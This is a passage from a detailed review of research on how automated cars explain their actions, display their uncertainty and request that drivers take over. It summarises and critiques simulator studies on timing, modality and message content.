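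The researchers' "what" instructions described where the car was going, such as to the left edge of the track, and their "why" instructions gave the reason, such as needing less grip in the bend. One group heard only the "what" instructions, another heard both kinds, and a third heard the "why" instructions but saw the car's path as a green line on the track. The researchers mainly measured how far people then drove from the racing line, the fastest path round the circuit.

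Compared with the control group, people who heard only the "what" instructions ended up about 0.3 metres closer to the line, and so did those who saw the line and heard the reasons. The group that heard both the instructions and the reasons did not improve reliably more than the control group. In interviews, its members described the amount of information as "overwhelming" or "a lot". People who saw the green line did not complain about this, although they also heard the reasons.

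This looks like the overload that Koo and colleagues suspected, and here the researchers did measure workload. Scores were highest for the group that heard everything (14.2) and lowest for the group that saw the line (11.9), but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also compared each group's improvement with the control group's, but a significant result for one group and not for another does not establish that those two groups differ. The interviews are the best evidence of overload in this study.

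Kaufman and colleagues attribute the difference to precision as well as quantity. A listener has to translate "the left edge" into a place on the track, while the green line marks the place directly. The effort of translating seems to have outweighed the advantage that multiple resource theory predicts for speech when people's eyes are busy. Similarly, a mark on the windscreen could show where an obstacle is more directly than the words "Obstacle ahead", if the driver is looking there.

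People who heard only the instructions for positioning the car gained 9 mph less top speed than the control group, and less acceleration. The researchers think they concentrated on the line at the expense of speed, which was covered in the reasons they did not hear. So a message can draw attention to its own subject and away from the rest of the task. That agrees with the Stanford finding that content matters, but "Car is braking" reports what the car is doing, while "move to the left edge" told learners what to do later. The learners also listened while the car drove, so they did not have to steer at the same time.

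### When the explanation is wrong

A real car may give the wrong reason for a correct action, for instance if it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of simulated driving, with explanations in speech and on the dashboard. Each person saw nine situations three times. The car drove correctly and identically in each version of a situation, and only the accuracy of the explanation changed. After each video, people said whether they would rely on the car or take control, and rated it from 0 to 10.

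| Explanation as the car brakes for a pedestrian | Would rely on the car | Confidence in its driving | Satisfaction with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | 36.5% | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 24.3% | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 16.0% | 2.8 | 2.2 |

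Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving itself, which surprised the researchers because the driving had not changed. Confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused a crash. People's general trust in automated vehicles hardly changed between the start and end of the session.

The loss of confidence may be reasonable. If the same software detects objects and explains decisions, a car that wrongly announces a cyclist has probably misidentified something, and next time the mistake could affect the braking. If separate software writes the explanations, the error may have no bearing on the driving, but a passenger cannot tell. For a Level 2 driver, a wrong reason could even be a useful sign that the car needs closer watching. The risk is that a driver takes over from a car that is handling the situation well.

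These results probably exaggerate the effect on an actual journey. Participants saw the same scene with one correct explanation and two wrong ones, which made the errors conspicuous, and they answered a question about taking control without having a steering wheel. A busy driver may not notice that the "cyclist" in an explanation was really a pedestrian. Still, the study identifies a drawback that Koo and colleagues did not examine, because all the reasons they describe were correct. A general message such as "obstacle ahead" is less likely to be wrong than "pedestrian crossing", though it gives the driver less information.

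### Reassuring words and deliberate silence

Both the tone and the content of an explanation can affect people. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, showed 270 people videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person saw one of these situations in three versions. The first gave only the car's status or decision, the second added a neutral reason, and the third gave the reason in soothing language.

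The plainest version is close to a "how" message, although the researchers call it "no explanation". Adding a reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale and improved people's feelings by 0.19. The soothing version improved their feelings by another 0.18 but did not reliably reduce perceived risk further. None of the versions made people more willing to use such a car.

Koo and colleagues, by contrast, reported that drivers felt worse when they heard both the action and the reason. The people in Jin and colleagues' study were watching a video of 15 to 25 seconds, so an extra sentence was almost no burden. Like Du and colleagues' passengers, they did not have to drive. So far, the people who disliked getting both the action and the reason were driving or trying to learn.

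Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, asked whether the car needs to speak at all. Their 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, wore virtual-reality headsets and rode as passengers in a simulated Level 4 car. On half of the rides, a voice announced every event immediately. On the other half, the voice followed a fixed plan based on the event and what the passenger was doing. It announced an emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds to report a later arrival time, and said nothing about a pedestrian if the passenger was already watching the road.

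People rated the selective voice as less interruptive than the one that announced everything, at 2.1 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale. Trust was just under 5 out of 7 for both. The selective voice was rated less useful, at 3.7 against 4.5, but the drop was reliable only for events it did not announce at all. This is partly because people were rating the usefulness of a message they had not received. Delayed messages were rated about as useful as immediate ones. This need not contradict Du and colleagues' finding on late explanations, since news of a later arrival is still useful after 20 seconds, while the reason for a completed lane change may not be.

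Eye measurements don't clearly show whether spoken explanations add to drivers' effort. When the pedestrian crossed, Hamid and colleagues' participants had wider pupils without an announcement than with one, which could mean that working out the situation alone took more effort. In a pilot test for *MRDrive* (2026), an open-source driving simulator, pupils tended to widen during critical events that came with explanations, but the pilot had only two participants.

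People who already had more trust in automated vehicles were much more likely to find the selective voice appropriate (*r* = 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Others wanted to hear about a pedestrian they could plainly see, because the announcement showed that the car had detected the pedestrian too. One participant complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

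That evidence would matter more to a Level 2 driver than to a passenger. But if the car sometimes stays silent to avoid interrupting, the driver cannot tell whether it is avoiding an interruption or has failed to detect the pedestrian.

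## Telling the driver how sure the car is

A spoken explanation usually concerns one action, such as braking for a pedestrian, while an uncertainty display shows throughout the drive how confident the automation is that it can handle the current conditions. If that confidence falls while the car is still driving normally, the driver can start watching the road before anything goes wrong.

### From a falling signal to a look at the road

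Kunze and colleagues describe the intended effect as a chain of steps. As the fog on the motorway thickens, the sensors work less well and the display changes. The driver notices the change, trusts the automation less, and looks up from the tablet more often, and so already knows about the car on the right when the takeover request sounds.

Any of these steps can fail. A driver absorbed in the tablet may miss the change, or notice it and carry on regardless. Looking up is also of limited use in the thickest fog, which hides the stationary vehicle until the last three seconds.

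A flashing display may make a driver look up whether or not their trust in the car has changed. Psychologists distinguish attention that people direct according to their aims from attention that a sudden flash or noise captures. Trust affects the first kind, because people choose to check on things they distrust. Since a flash can capture the second kind, a safer takeover is not enough to show that the display worked by adjusting trust.

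### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) ran an early test of the idea in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*. Participants did other tasks in a simulator while a highly automated car drove. In unclear situations, a schematic face with an uncertain expression appeared behind the steering wheel for one group but not the other. Every participant experienced both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation.

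When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also seemed to have better situation awareness and to know more about the automation's fallibility. They trusted the automation more, although the symbol drew attention to the automation's weaknesses.

The face was either present or absent, so it could not show a gradual decline. In the same year, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested a display of seven bars, each showing one level of confidence, with 59 drivers in simulated snow. Drivers with the bars spent more time looking away from the road than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the automation less.

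A good display could raise or lower average trust, so the two experiments may not conflict. Suppose the automation can handle 95% of situations in clear weather and 60% in snow, and a driver encounters each condition half the time. If drivers learn this and adjust their trust to match, their average trust will be 77.5%. That is an increase for a driver who began with 70% trust in all conditions and a decrease for one who began with 90%, but both end up better calibrated. To detect this improvement, researchers have to measure trust separately in good and bad conditions.

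Kunze and colleagues used an animated heart to show how sure the car was during a drive through fog. Half of their 34 participants saw the heart behind the steering wheel, with its pulse in beats per minute. The researchers chose a heartbeat because people's hearts beat faster under stress and small changes in a pulse are easier to show than small changes in a facial expression. They tied the pulse to visibility because water droplets scatter the signals of the laser sensors that automated cars use.

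Between the two ends of the scale, the pulse falls in a straight line as visibility rises:

pulse = 140 − 90 × (visibility in metres − 91) / (1,006 − 91)

At a visibility of 396 metres, for example, the fraction is 305/915, or one third. A third of 90 is 30, so the pulse is 110. The last column below shows how long a car at 70 mph takes to cover the visible distance.

| Visibility | Pulse (beats per minute) | Time between beats | Time to cover the visible distance |
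|---|---|---|---|
| 1,006 m | 50 | 1.2 s | 32 s |
| 701 m | 80 | 0.75 s | 22 s |
| 396 m | 110 | 0.55 s | 13 s |
| 91 m | 140 | 0.43 s | 3 s |

Each step adds 30 beats, but the steps are not equally important to a driver who may have to take over. At 110 beats, the driver can still see an obstacle 13 seconds away, well beyond the seven-second time budget. At 140, the driver can't see as far as the car travels in seven seconds. Yet the change from 110 to 140 looks no more serious on the display than the change from 50 to 80. However, the screen also turned red for half a second whenever the pulse rose, and that kind of signal can attract a glance directly.

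### Safer takeovers, at a price

The heartbeat group did better on several measures of takeover performance and awareness, but worse on effort. In the table, *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, so a *d* of 1 is a large difference.

| Measure | With the heartbeat | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the traffic | 46 of 68 | 33 of 68 | Reliable (*p* = 0.037) |
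| Smallest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s | Reliable (*d* = 0.77) |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | Reliable (*d* = 0.96) |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s | Not reliable |
| Effort, out of 7 | 5.5 | 3.7 | Reliable (*d* about 1.5) |
| Frustration, out of 7 | 3.3 | 3.2 | Not reliable |

Drivers with the heartbeat steered round the stationary vehicle more gently, and their time to collision was over a second longer. The evidence for better awareness is weaker than its *p*-value suggests, because the test treats the 68 answers in each group as independent, although they came from 17 people who each answered four questions. The driving results come from only one takeover per person. If the researchers had corrected for testing four aspects of the takeover, the difference in sideways acceleration would have remained significant, but the difference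 in time to collision would not.

Trust changed much as the chain predicts. In the researchers' statistical model, each step from thicker to thinner fog raised trust by about 16 percentage points in the heartbeat group and by less than one point in the group without the display. Drivers in the second group could also see the fog when they looked up, but apparently did not connect it with how well the car could drive.

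Some of this difference may have arisen because participants repeated what the display had shown them. Someone who sees a racing pulse and is then asked how far they trust the system can easily guess that the answer should be lower. But where participants looked suggests that the display affected more than their answers. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the takeover request, the heartbeat group spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the 40 clear seconds before the fog, and 22 points less looking at the tablet. The other group's gaze hardly changed.

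These results show that trust had better resolution, since it varied with the conditions. It is harder to say whether trust was also better calibrated, because that depends on how reliable the simulated automation was in each density of fog. The automation drove without fault until its single failure, so its reliability in each density is hard to estimate.

The display also slowed drivers' work on the non-driving task. In the model, drivers with the heartbeat solved about 12 fewer search puzzles a minute than the other group in the thickest fog, and about two fewer in clear air. The loss in thick fog was intended, because drivers should then stop searching a tablet and watch the road. The loss in clear air had no such benefit, because the automation was working well and drivers were using some of their free time to check that it was.

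The heartbeat group's extra effort showed in their eye movements. Even in clear air, they made about ten more glances a minute at the road, instruments or display than the other group. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display, or seven seconds in every minute. Participants particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. Effort was the only one of the six workload ratings that differed reliably between the groups, and the frustration ratings give no sign that the racing heart upset people.

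Helldin and colleagues' drivers, by contrast, looked away from the road more when they had a display. Both patterns could be safe if drivers look at the road when the automation is struggling. Drivers who trust the display to change visibly may be free to look away in good conditions, but having to keep checking it takes up their visual attention in all conditions. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking the display on long journeys with a car that drives well. They cite a 2017 study by Large and colleagues in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it.

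### Signals that need no reading

If checking is the main drawback, one remedy is a signal drivers can notice while looking at something else. In *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) developed a "peripheral awareness display" of this kind and compared it with the heartbeat in a simulator. He and his colleagues had earlier proposed combining lights at the edge of vision with vibrations in the seat. The new display kept the heartbeat's benefits for driving and trust, while drivers made fewer monitoring glances and reported less effort. It is therefore a better choice for a Level 3 driver who is reading, provided drivers still notice the lights and vibrations once they are used to them.

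More detail worked against this in another of Kunze's simulator experiments, which split the uncertainty information by function so that drivers could tell which part of the driving was in doubt. He concluded that designers should pay particular attention to workload when they add such detail. The detail does have a purpose, because people tend to merge their trust in the separate parts of a system. Doubts about lane keeping may therefore also make them distrust speed control that is working properly.

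Augmented reality, which makes computer images appear to lie on the road ahead, might show the same detail without taking the driver's eyes off the road. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) designed one set of markings for steering and another for speed control. They asked 46 people to put pictures of the markings in order. The markings varied in one of 11 ways, such as colour, size, transparency or flashing speed, with three levels of each.

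People were most consistent when they ranked colours by seriousness. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, changes of hue scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed control, while changes in pattern coarseness scored 0.75 and 0.52. So most people could tell which of three colours was the most serious, but they often disagreed about patterns.

The researchers asked people to sort by urgency because participants in a pilot study had struggled with the concepts of uncertainty and reliability. A driver who understands red as "urgent" may therefore not realise that it means "the automation may fail". The 46 people in the experiment also sat at a monitor with nothing else to do, so the results show which signals people can put in order, but not how well those signals work in traffic.

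Another option is to move the non-driving task to the windscreen, so that a driver watching a film is already facing the road. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) presents three designs for this arrangement, meant to draw the driver's gaze from the film or other activity to the traffic. However, Kunze and his colleagues warn in their 2018 paper that drivers reading ordinary text or symbols on a windscreen attend to those images instead of the road beyond, and may perform worse even though they like the display better.

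### Sound, touch and a growing cloud

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) combined several of these signals in a simulated Level 2 car. Forty people aged 39 to 65 used the simulator in three weekly sessions. One group had a basic display that showed whether each part of the automation was on. The other group also saw a cloud displayed behind the steering wheel, which turned yellow and then grew large and red as the automation approached its limits. A pop-up gave the reason and told the driver what to do. Falling notes and three jerks of the steering wheel signalled that the automation had stopped steering.

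In the first and last drives, each half an hour long, the car encountered 20 bends, traffic jams, patches of fog and stretches with worn road markings. One event of each type exceeded the automation's limits. The researchers measured how well drivers then controlled the car by its distance from the centre of the lane or, in traffic jams, from the vehicle in front.

| Event | Warning on screen for | Looked at the instruments more with the cloud? | Controlled the car better with the cloud? |
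|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 20 s | Yes | No |
| Traffic jam | 8 s | No | No |
| Worn markings | 3 s | Yes | No |
| Fog | 3 s | No | Yes |

In fog, drivers with the richer interface averaged about 0.30 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. The paper's running text swaps the two averages, but its table and conclusion agree with each other. The difference (*p* = 0.007) would still be significant after correcting for the four events tested.

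Fog was the only situation in which the interface helped drivers keep the car closer to the centre without looking at the instruments more. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers noticed the cloud at the edge of their vision in fog, whereas in bends they read the pop-up. If so, reading the text took attention that they needed for steering. But the interface also used sounds and jerks of the wheel, and either could have produced the result in fog. An experiment with the cloud alone would be needed to find out whether it was responsible.

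Reading the richer interface helped drivers recognise that the automation could not handle every bend. They scored 6.2 out of 10 for accuracy, against 4.3 for the other drivers, but steered no better when the automation failed in a bend. Knowing that a limit exists is evidently not enough to prepare a driver for reaching it.

The richer interface also raised the workload score from 16.2 to 21.6 out of 60, though the score was low in both groups and fell with practice. Trust rose by a median of one point out of ten between the first and last drives with the richer interface, and did not change with the basic one. The researchers regard this increase in trust as a benefit, but it could also be a risk, since drivers with the richer interface handled three of the four failures no better than those with the basic one.

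### Drawing uncertain paths

A single gauge cannot show what the car is unsure about. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) used lines drawn on the road to show where the car was going and where it expected other vehicles to go. The lines changed from blue close to each vehicle to red further ahead, where the prediction was less certain.

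In the first of two online studies, 280 people each watched a two-minute video of a simulated city ride. Twelve versions combined three shapes of path with colour, fading, both or neither, and a thirteenth showed no paths. The researchers found no reliable difference between the versions in trust, perceived safety, mental workload or overall situation awareness. Fading paths were somewhat harder to understand. According to the abstract, colour conveys uncertainty best, but in the full results no option was clearly best, and the researchers justified choosing a coloured line partly by citing earlier research.

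The simulated colours also carried little information about the traffic. The software had access to every vehicle's route and spread the same range of colours along each line, so a vehicle about to do something unexpected looked like any other. The colours showed that the distant future is less certain than the near future, which viewers presumably already knew.

In the second study, researchers used a working prediction program and showed 238 people film from a real drive. Average trust was 3.7 out of 5 when the video included the car's own planned path and 3.4 when it did not. Adding the predicted paths of other vehicles made people rate the car's steering and its braking and acceleration more highly. The steering rating rose from 5.1 out of 7 with no paths to 6.0 with only the other vehicles' paths.

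A person had driven the car during filming, and the driving was the same in every version, so the lines improved only people's opinion of it. All the lines in this second study were coloured by uncertainty, so it cannot show whether the colours made people more cautious, though one participant said the colours made them doubt the car. All of these people were watching a video and could not take over.

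### When the automation is confident and wrong

All of these displays depend on a signal that changes when the automation is likely to fail. Some causes of failure are easy to signal. Monsaingeon and colleagues' indicator was designed to predict trouble in a bend from the radius of the bend and the speed of the car:

sideways acceleration = speed² / radius

At 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, a car taking a bend with a radius of 200 metres has a lateral acceleration of 3.1 m/s². Slowing to 85 km/h reduces this to 2.8 m/s². If the automation can steer only up to 3 m/s², the car can display a warning well before the bend, as long as its map is right.

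A display of the car's confidence may not reveal a recognition error. Suppose the air is clear and the software mistakes the stationary vehicle on the motorway, an unusual trailer, for part of a bridge. The software may give this classification a high confidence score, because a neural network (a program that learns from examples) can give high scores even for objects unlike any it has learned from. A display based on that score would show high confidence. Kunze and colleagues' heart display would also signal low uncertainty, at 50 beats per minute, because its pulse reflects only the fog.

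Two safeguards the driver expects to have then fail. The display gives them no reason to look up, and the car doesn't request a takeover because the automation hasn't detected anything it can't handle. If the display and the takeover request rely on the same perception software, one mistake can make both fail. A Level 3 driver reading a report may reach the trailer without any warning. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road, but may have learned from the display that this is unnecessary when the car shows high confidence.

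Kunze argues that one reason to display uncertainty is that drivers cannot be expected to memorise limits that even the developers may not know about. But a limit unknown to the developers may also be missing from the display.

How much this matters depends on how many failures the display signals in advance and how far drivers adjust their behaviour to it. Let *f* be the share of failures that the display signals. Drivers watch the road for a share *h* of the time when it shows doubt and a share *l* when it shows confidence. The share of failures that occur while the driver is watching is then

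*f* × *h* + (1 − *f*) × *l*

Suppose drivers without a confidence display watch the road 30% of the time. Drivers with one watch it 60% of the time when the display shows that the car is unsure, and 10% of the time when it does not. If the display signals uncertainty in 80 out of 100 failures, drivers are watching during 48 of those and 2 of the other 20. That makes 50, compared with 30 without a display. If it signals uncertainty in only 20 failures, they are watching during 12 of those and 8 of the other 80. That makes 20, which is worse than having no display. With these invented figures, the display helps only if it signals uncertainty in more than 40% of failures.

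The danger is that drivers will watch less than they otherwise would when the display shows low uncertainty. In clear air, Kunze and colleagues' drivers glanced at driving-related areas more often than drivers without the display, and their trust in the car was not reliably higher. Helldin and colleagues' drivers, however, did look away more overall. Ordinary drivers may well come to rely on the display after months in which its low-uncertainty readings have always been right, and a 20-minute experiment cannot rule that out.

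A more pessimistic display would signal a larger share of failures but also produce more false alarms. If the heart on the display races through every foggy commute and nothing happens, drivers may learn to ignore it. The later section on intervention covers how much doubt should make a driver take over rather than just look up.

When the display draws a line for each vehicle's predicted path, a driver who is watching the road can partly check what the car has detected, because an undetected vehicle has no line in front of it. But the line for a detected vehicle may be misleading. The prediction program that Colley and colleagues used had won a forecasting competition in 2019, yet it missed in 63% of cases on a standard set of recorded traffic. The program produced six possible paths for each vehicle, and the researchers drew only the most probable to avoid clutter, so a driver would not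 see if another of the six turned across their path.

Designers can at least avoid messages that claim more than the display measures. If the signal reflects only fog, "Visibility good" is safer than "System confident" because it leaves open whether the car has recognised what is on the road. Kunze and colleagues' experiment did not test what happens when a reassuring signal is wrong, since its only failure came after the pulse had been at its maximum for 40 seconds. Repeating the drive with the stationary vehicle in clear air and the pulse at 50 would show whether drivers with the display do worse than drivers without one.

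## What to say when the driver must take over

An uncertainty display can prompt a driver to look up while the car can still drive itself. A takeover request leaves the driver only seconds to respond. The request may be just an alarm, or it may also give the reason, identify the hazard or suggest a manoeuvre. Any added information takes up some of that time.

### From the alarm to the manoeuvre

In a takeover, the steps from signal to response described earlier fall into five stages, and different information helps at different points.

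| Stage | In the fog drive | Information that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the request | The driver hears the alarm while searching the tablet | A sound or a vibration |
| Looking up | The driver's eyes move to the windscreen | A sound or a vibration |
| Regaining situation awareness | The driver finds the stationary vehicle and the car on the right | The reason for the request, or a marker on the hazard |
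| Choosing a manoeuvre | The driver decides to brake until the other car has passed | A sign that the next lane is free or occupied, or an instruction |
| Carrying it out | The driver brakes, then steers round the vehicle | A path marked on the road |

The stages overlap, because drivers can reach for the wheel while still working out what is happening. Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) timed several of them in a simulator study, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. When the lane beside them was free and the request was only a vibration in the seat, drivers looked at the windscreen after a median of 1.4 seconds. They had a hand on the wheel after 2.1 seconds but took 7.0 seconds to cross into the next lane.

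Takeover time, the usual measure of a takeover, ends with the driver's first deliberate input. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, researchers usually define this as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Takeover time doesn't measure whether that input is safe, so a driver who quickly steers into an occupied lane can still record a short time.

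### Spending a seven-second budget

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h requests a takeover when it is seven seconds, or 194 metres, from a stationary vehicle. A two-second spoken message uses 29% of that time, and the car covers about 56 metres while the message plays.

The harm depends on whether the driver responds during the message or waits for it to end. Suppose the driver then needs 2.7 seconds to reach the brake, which is close to the average in simulator studies. The gentlest steady braking that will stop the car in time is

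deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance left)

| The driver starts to respond | Braking begins after | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the message starts | 2.7 s | 119 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| As the message ends | 4.7 s | 64 m | 6.0 m/s² |

Waiting for the message to end nearly doubles the braking needed, to a level that may be impossible on a slippery road. In an experiment by Kutchek and Jeon, a few participants did let a warning sound finish before taking over, and this led to a crash in the simulator (cited in Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021, *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*).

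The longest spoken request in Colley and colleagues' own tests was an instruction to take control because of roadworks, followed by the distance and the speed limit. At 150 words a minute, its 16 words take more than six seconds to say, which is almost all the time available when the driver has seven seconds to take over.

### How much time drivers need

Liang and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 results from earlier experiments. The averages for individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within an experiment, most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a time limit that suits the average driver may be too short for the slowest. Stanton and colleagues mention drivers who needed up to 15 seconds even in urgent situations.

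Takeovers in real cars have looked quicker than those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported, and they treat the gap as a reason for caution about applying simulator results to the road. Ordinary drivers may not be as quick as this average, because the comparison does not account for what people were doing before the request. Someone already watching the road should respond sooner than someone reading.

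Researchers have often used a time budget of seven seconds for distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues report doubts about this figure and cite a 2013 finding by Gold and colleagues that drivers given seven seconds had poor situation awareness. The studies they list recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the recommended budget is about 8.7 seconds, made up of 2.65 seconds of takeover time and 6.00 seconds for completing the manoeuvre, which Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer.

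That average depends heavily on which time budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies on the list, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer, so those studies cannot show where extra time stops helping. Wan and Wu tested a much wider range, from 3 to 60 seconds, and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Very long budgets improve safety little further, and drivers may mistake a takeover request for a false alarm if it comes long before any visible problem.

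A longer budget also requires the car to recognise its limit from further away. At 70 mph, the speed of the fog drive, the car travels 313 metres in ten seconds. It can anticipate roadworks on its map from that distance, but perhaps not a stationary vehicle in fog. Designers therefore cannot make time for long messages just by issuing every request earlier. Liang and colleagues favour budgets that vary with the driver and the situation, which a later section covers.

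Drivers who have more time to take over use some of it. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, takeover time averaged 2.10 seconds when drivers had five seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. The slower response may be better if the driver uses the extra time to check the next lane.

### Getting the driver's attention

Drivers respond most slowly to a takeover request when it is only a silent message on a screen. *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021) reviews 25 simulator experiments on takeover interfaces at Levels 3 and 4. In one, drivers reading magazines took 6.2 seconds to put their hands on the wheel after a visual request, and 2.3 seconds when a sound came with it. In another, drivers playing a tablet game took 6.9 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.2 seconds to a sound and 2.9 seconds to a vibration.

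Adding a visual signal to a sound can slow the takeover. In one experiment, average takeover time rose from 3.2 seconds with sound alone to 4.6 seconds with sound and a visual signal. In another, it rose from 4.3 to 4.9 seconds when an icon accompanied the sound, which the researchers attributed to the time needed to process the icon. A driver who has heard the alarm already knows that something is wrong, so the icon may only draw their eyes to the dashboard when they should be looking at the road.

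Showing the takeover request on the device the driver is using has made little difference. In one experiment, drivers responded in 3.78 seconds to a sound and a dashboard message, and in 3.44 seconds when the request also appeared on their phone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of signal mainly affects the first reaction, and matters less in the later stages of a takeover or when drivers have more time.

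### A plain alarm against a message with meaning

In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, an August preprint, Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) separated the type of signal from its content. They analysed data from 40 people aged 18 to 44 in a Level 3 simulator. None reported hearing loss, but half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. The requests used pictures, seat vibrations, or both, but no sound.

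The car was travelling at 60 mph in the middle of three lanes when roadworks blocked the way, and drivers had to brake and then choose the left or right lane. The plain request was a red circle or a vibration in the middle of the seat. The instruction was an arrow or a vibration pattern directed towards the safer lane. The informative request showed another car approaching from behind on one side, or moved a vibration up that side of the seat.

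Drivers first touched the controls after 1.45 seconds with the plain request, 1.58 seconds with the informative one and 1.61 seconds with the instruction. At 60 mph, a car travels about four metres in the extra time. The delay came from the requests that used vibration, and when the request was only a picture, its content made no reliable difference to reaction time. Drivers may therefore have been slowed by decoding unfamiliar vibrations rather than by understanding what the request meant. An instruction given by vibration alone was particularly hard to follow, and drivers took 2.9 seconds to start steering.

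When the plain request combined a picture with vibration, drivers reacted fastest but handled the car most abruptly, with a peak acceleration of 9.1 m/s², close to that of a falling object. The peak was 7.6 m/s² with informative requests. Chu and colleagues suggest that the information helped drivers plan the manoeuvre before they began it. They do not report how often drivers chose the safer lane, so the study shows how smoothly drivers responded but not whether they made the right choice.

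Earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether messages that carry meaning slow people down. Chu and colleagues cite one in which drivers took longest to process the plain request, and two with opposite findings on whether instructions or information work faster. Their own result is therefore weak support for a general rule that plain alarms are quickest.

Blocking participants' hearing made no reliable difference to any measure, as expected, because the takeover requests never used sound. But 20 people per group are too few to rule out a small effect. Participants reacted about a quarter of a second faster to a picture and a vibration together than to either alone, which is encouraging for deaf drivers. However, people who have lived with hearing loss for years may scan the road differently from students wearing earplugs.

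### Cues that show what to do

Stanton and colleagues tested whether a cue on the road helps drivers make better choices. Their 25 participants, with an average age of 26, played Angry Birds on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h. The seat vibrated 12 seconds before the car would have hit a slow vehicle ahead, while a group of faster cars was approaching in the left (overtaking) lane.

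In half of the takeovers, the faster cars were 165 metres behind and the driver had time to overtake. In the other half, they were only 50 metres behind, and the driver had to brake and let them pass. Each participant faced both situations three times with each of four interfaces. One gave only the vibration. The others added augmented-reality images:

- a blue sphere round the slow vehicle;
- a green carpet on the left lane when it was free, or a red barrier along its edge when it was not;
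- a green arrow to the left when the driver could overtake, or a red arrow pointing backwards when the driver should brake.

| | Vibration only | Sphere | Carpet | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the windscreen, left lane free (median) | 1.4 s | 1.6 s | 1.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Overtook in time when the left lane was free | 96% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Braked needlessly when the left lane was free | 12% | 33% | 3% | 7% |
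| Crossed into the left lane when it was free (median) | 7.0 s | 6.7 s | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Waited when the left lane was occupied | 77% | 79% | 85% | 84% |

The images did not reliably change how soon drivers looked up or first moved the wheel. But with the carpet or the arrow, drivers crossed into the free lane about 1.4 seconds sooner than with the vibration alone, a statistically significant difference. Drivers also made more correct choices with the images, although the paper reports no statistical test of this difference. When the left lane was occupied, the improvement was five or six more correct choices out of 75.

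The sphere performed worst when the lane was free, even though it marked the hazard accurately. Drivers may have read it as a warning to stop, or they may have needed time to work out what it meant. The sphere marked a problem the driver could already see, whereas the carpet gives information the driver would otherwise have to look in the mirror to get.

The order of events may have made the sphere look worse than it was. Braking and overtaking alternated throughout the drive with the other three interfaces, so an observant participant could have guessed what came next, but the order was less regular with the sphere. Needless braking also became rarer as people gained experience, so the less regular order could account for some of the difference.

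In about 15% of the takeovers with the carpet or arrow, drivers moved into the path of the faster cars when they should have waited, even though the advice was correct. Stanton and colleagues suggest that advice might need more authority, for example from a voice. But stronger advice is also more dangerous when it is wrong. Drivers with the arrow turned their heads away from the road ahead slightly less during part of the braking scenario. They may have been relying on the arrow instead of checking the left lane, or they may just have been looking at it. The experiment never included a wrong cue, but if the car showed a green arrow towards an occupied lane, a driver who trusted it could steer into another vehicle.

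The car needs good information about the traffic to give such advice. Colley and colleagues point out that a car with all the relevant information could perhaps handle the situation without the driver. An arrow makes most sense when the car can still perceive the traffic but cannot continue for another reason, such as a rule against driving through roadworks. If dirt or fog has disabled its sensors, the car may be unable to detect which lane is free, and the driver can trust only the alarm.

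### Does more detail improve situation awareness?

Colley and colleagues doubted that detailed takeover requests help drivers understand the scene. They had 225 people each watch one of nine one-minute videos of an automated ride towards a construction site. In the comparison video, the car gave no warning. In the other eight, a request appeared with a warning tone 11 seconds before the end. These requests had four levels of detail, each shown with and without a voice.

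| Level of detail | What the request conveyed |
|---|---|
| Lowest | The need to take over and the time left |
| Second | The reason as well |
| Third | The distance, the speed limit and nearby vehicles |
| Highest | The same kind of data, with things such as road signs highlighted in the scene |

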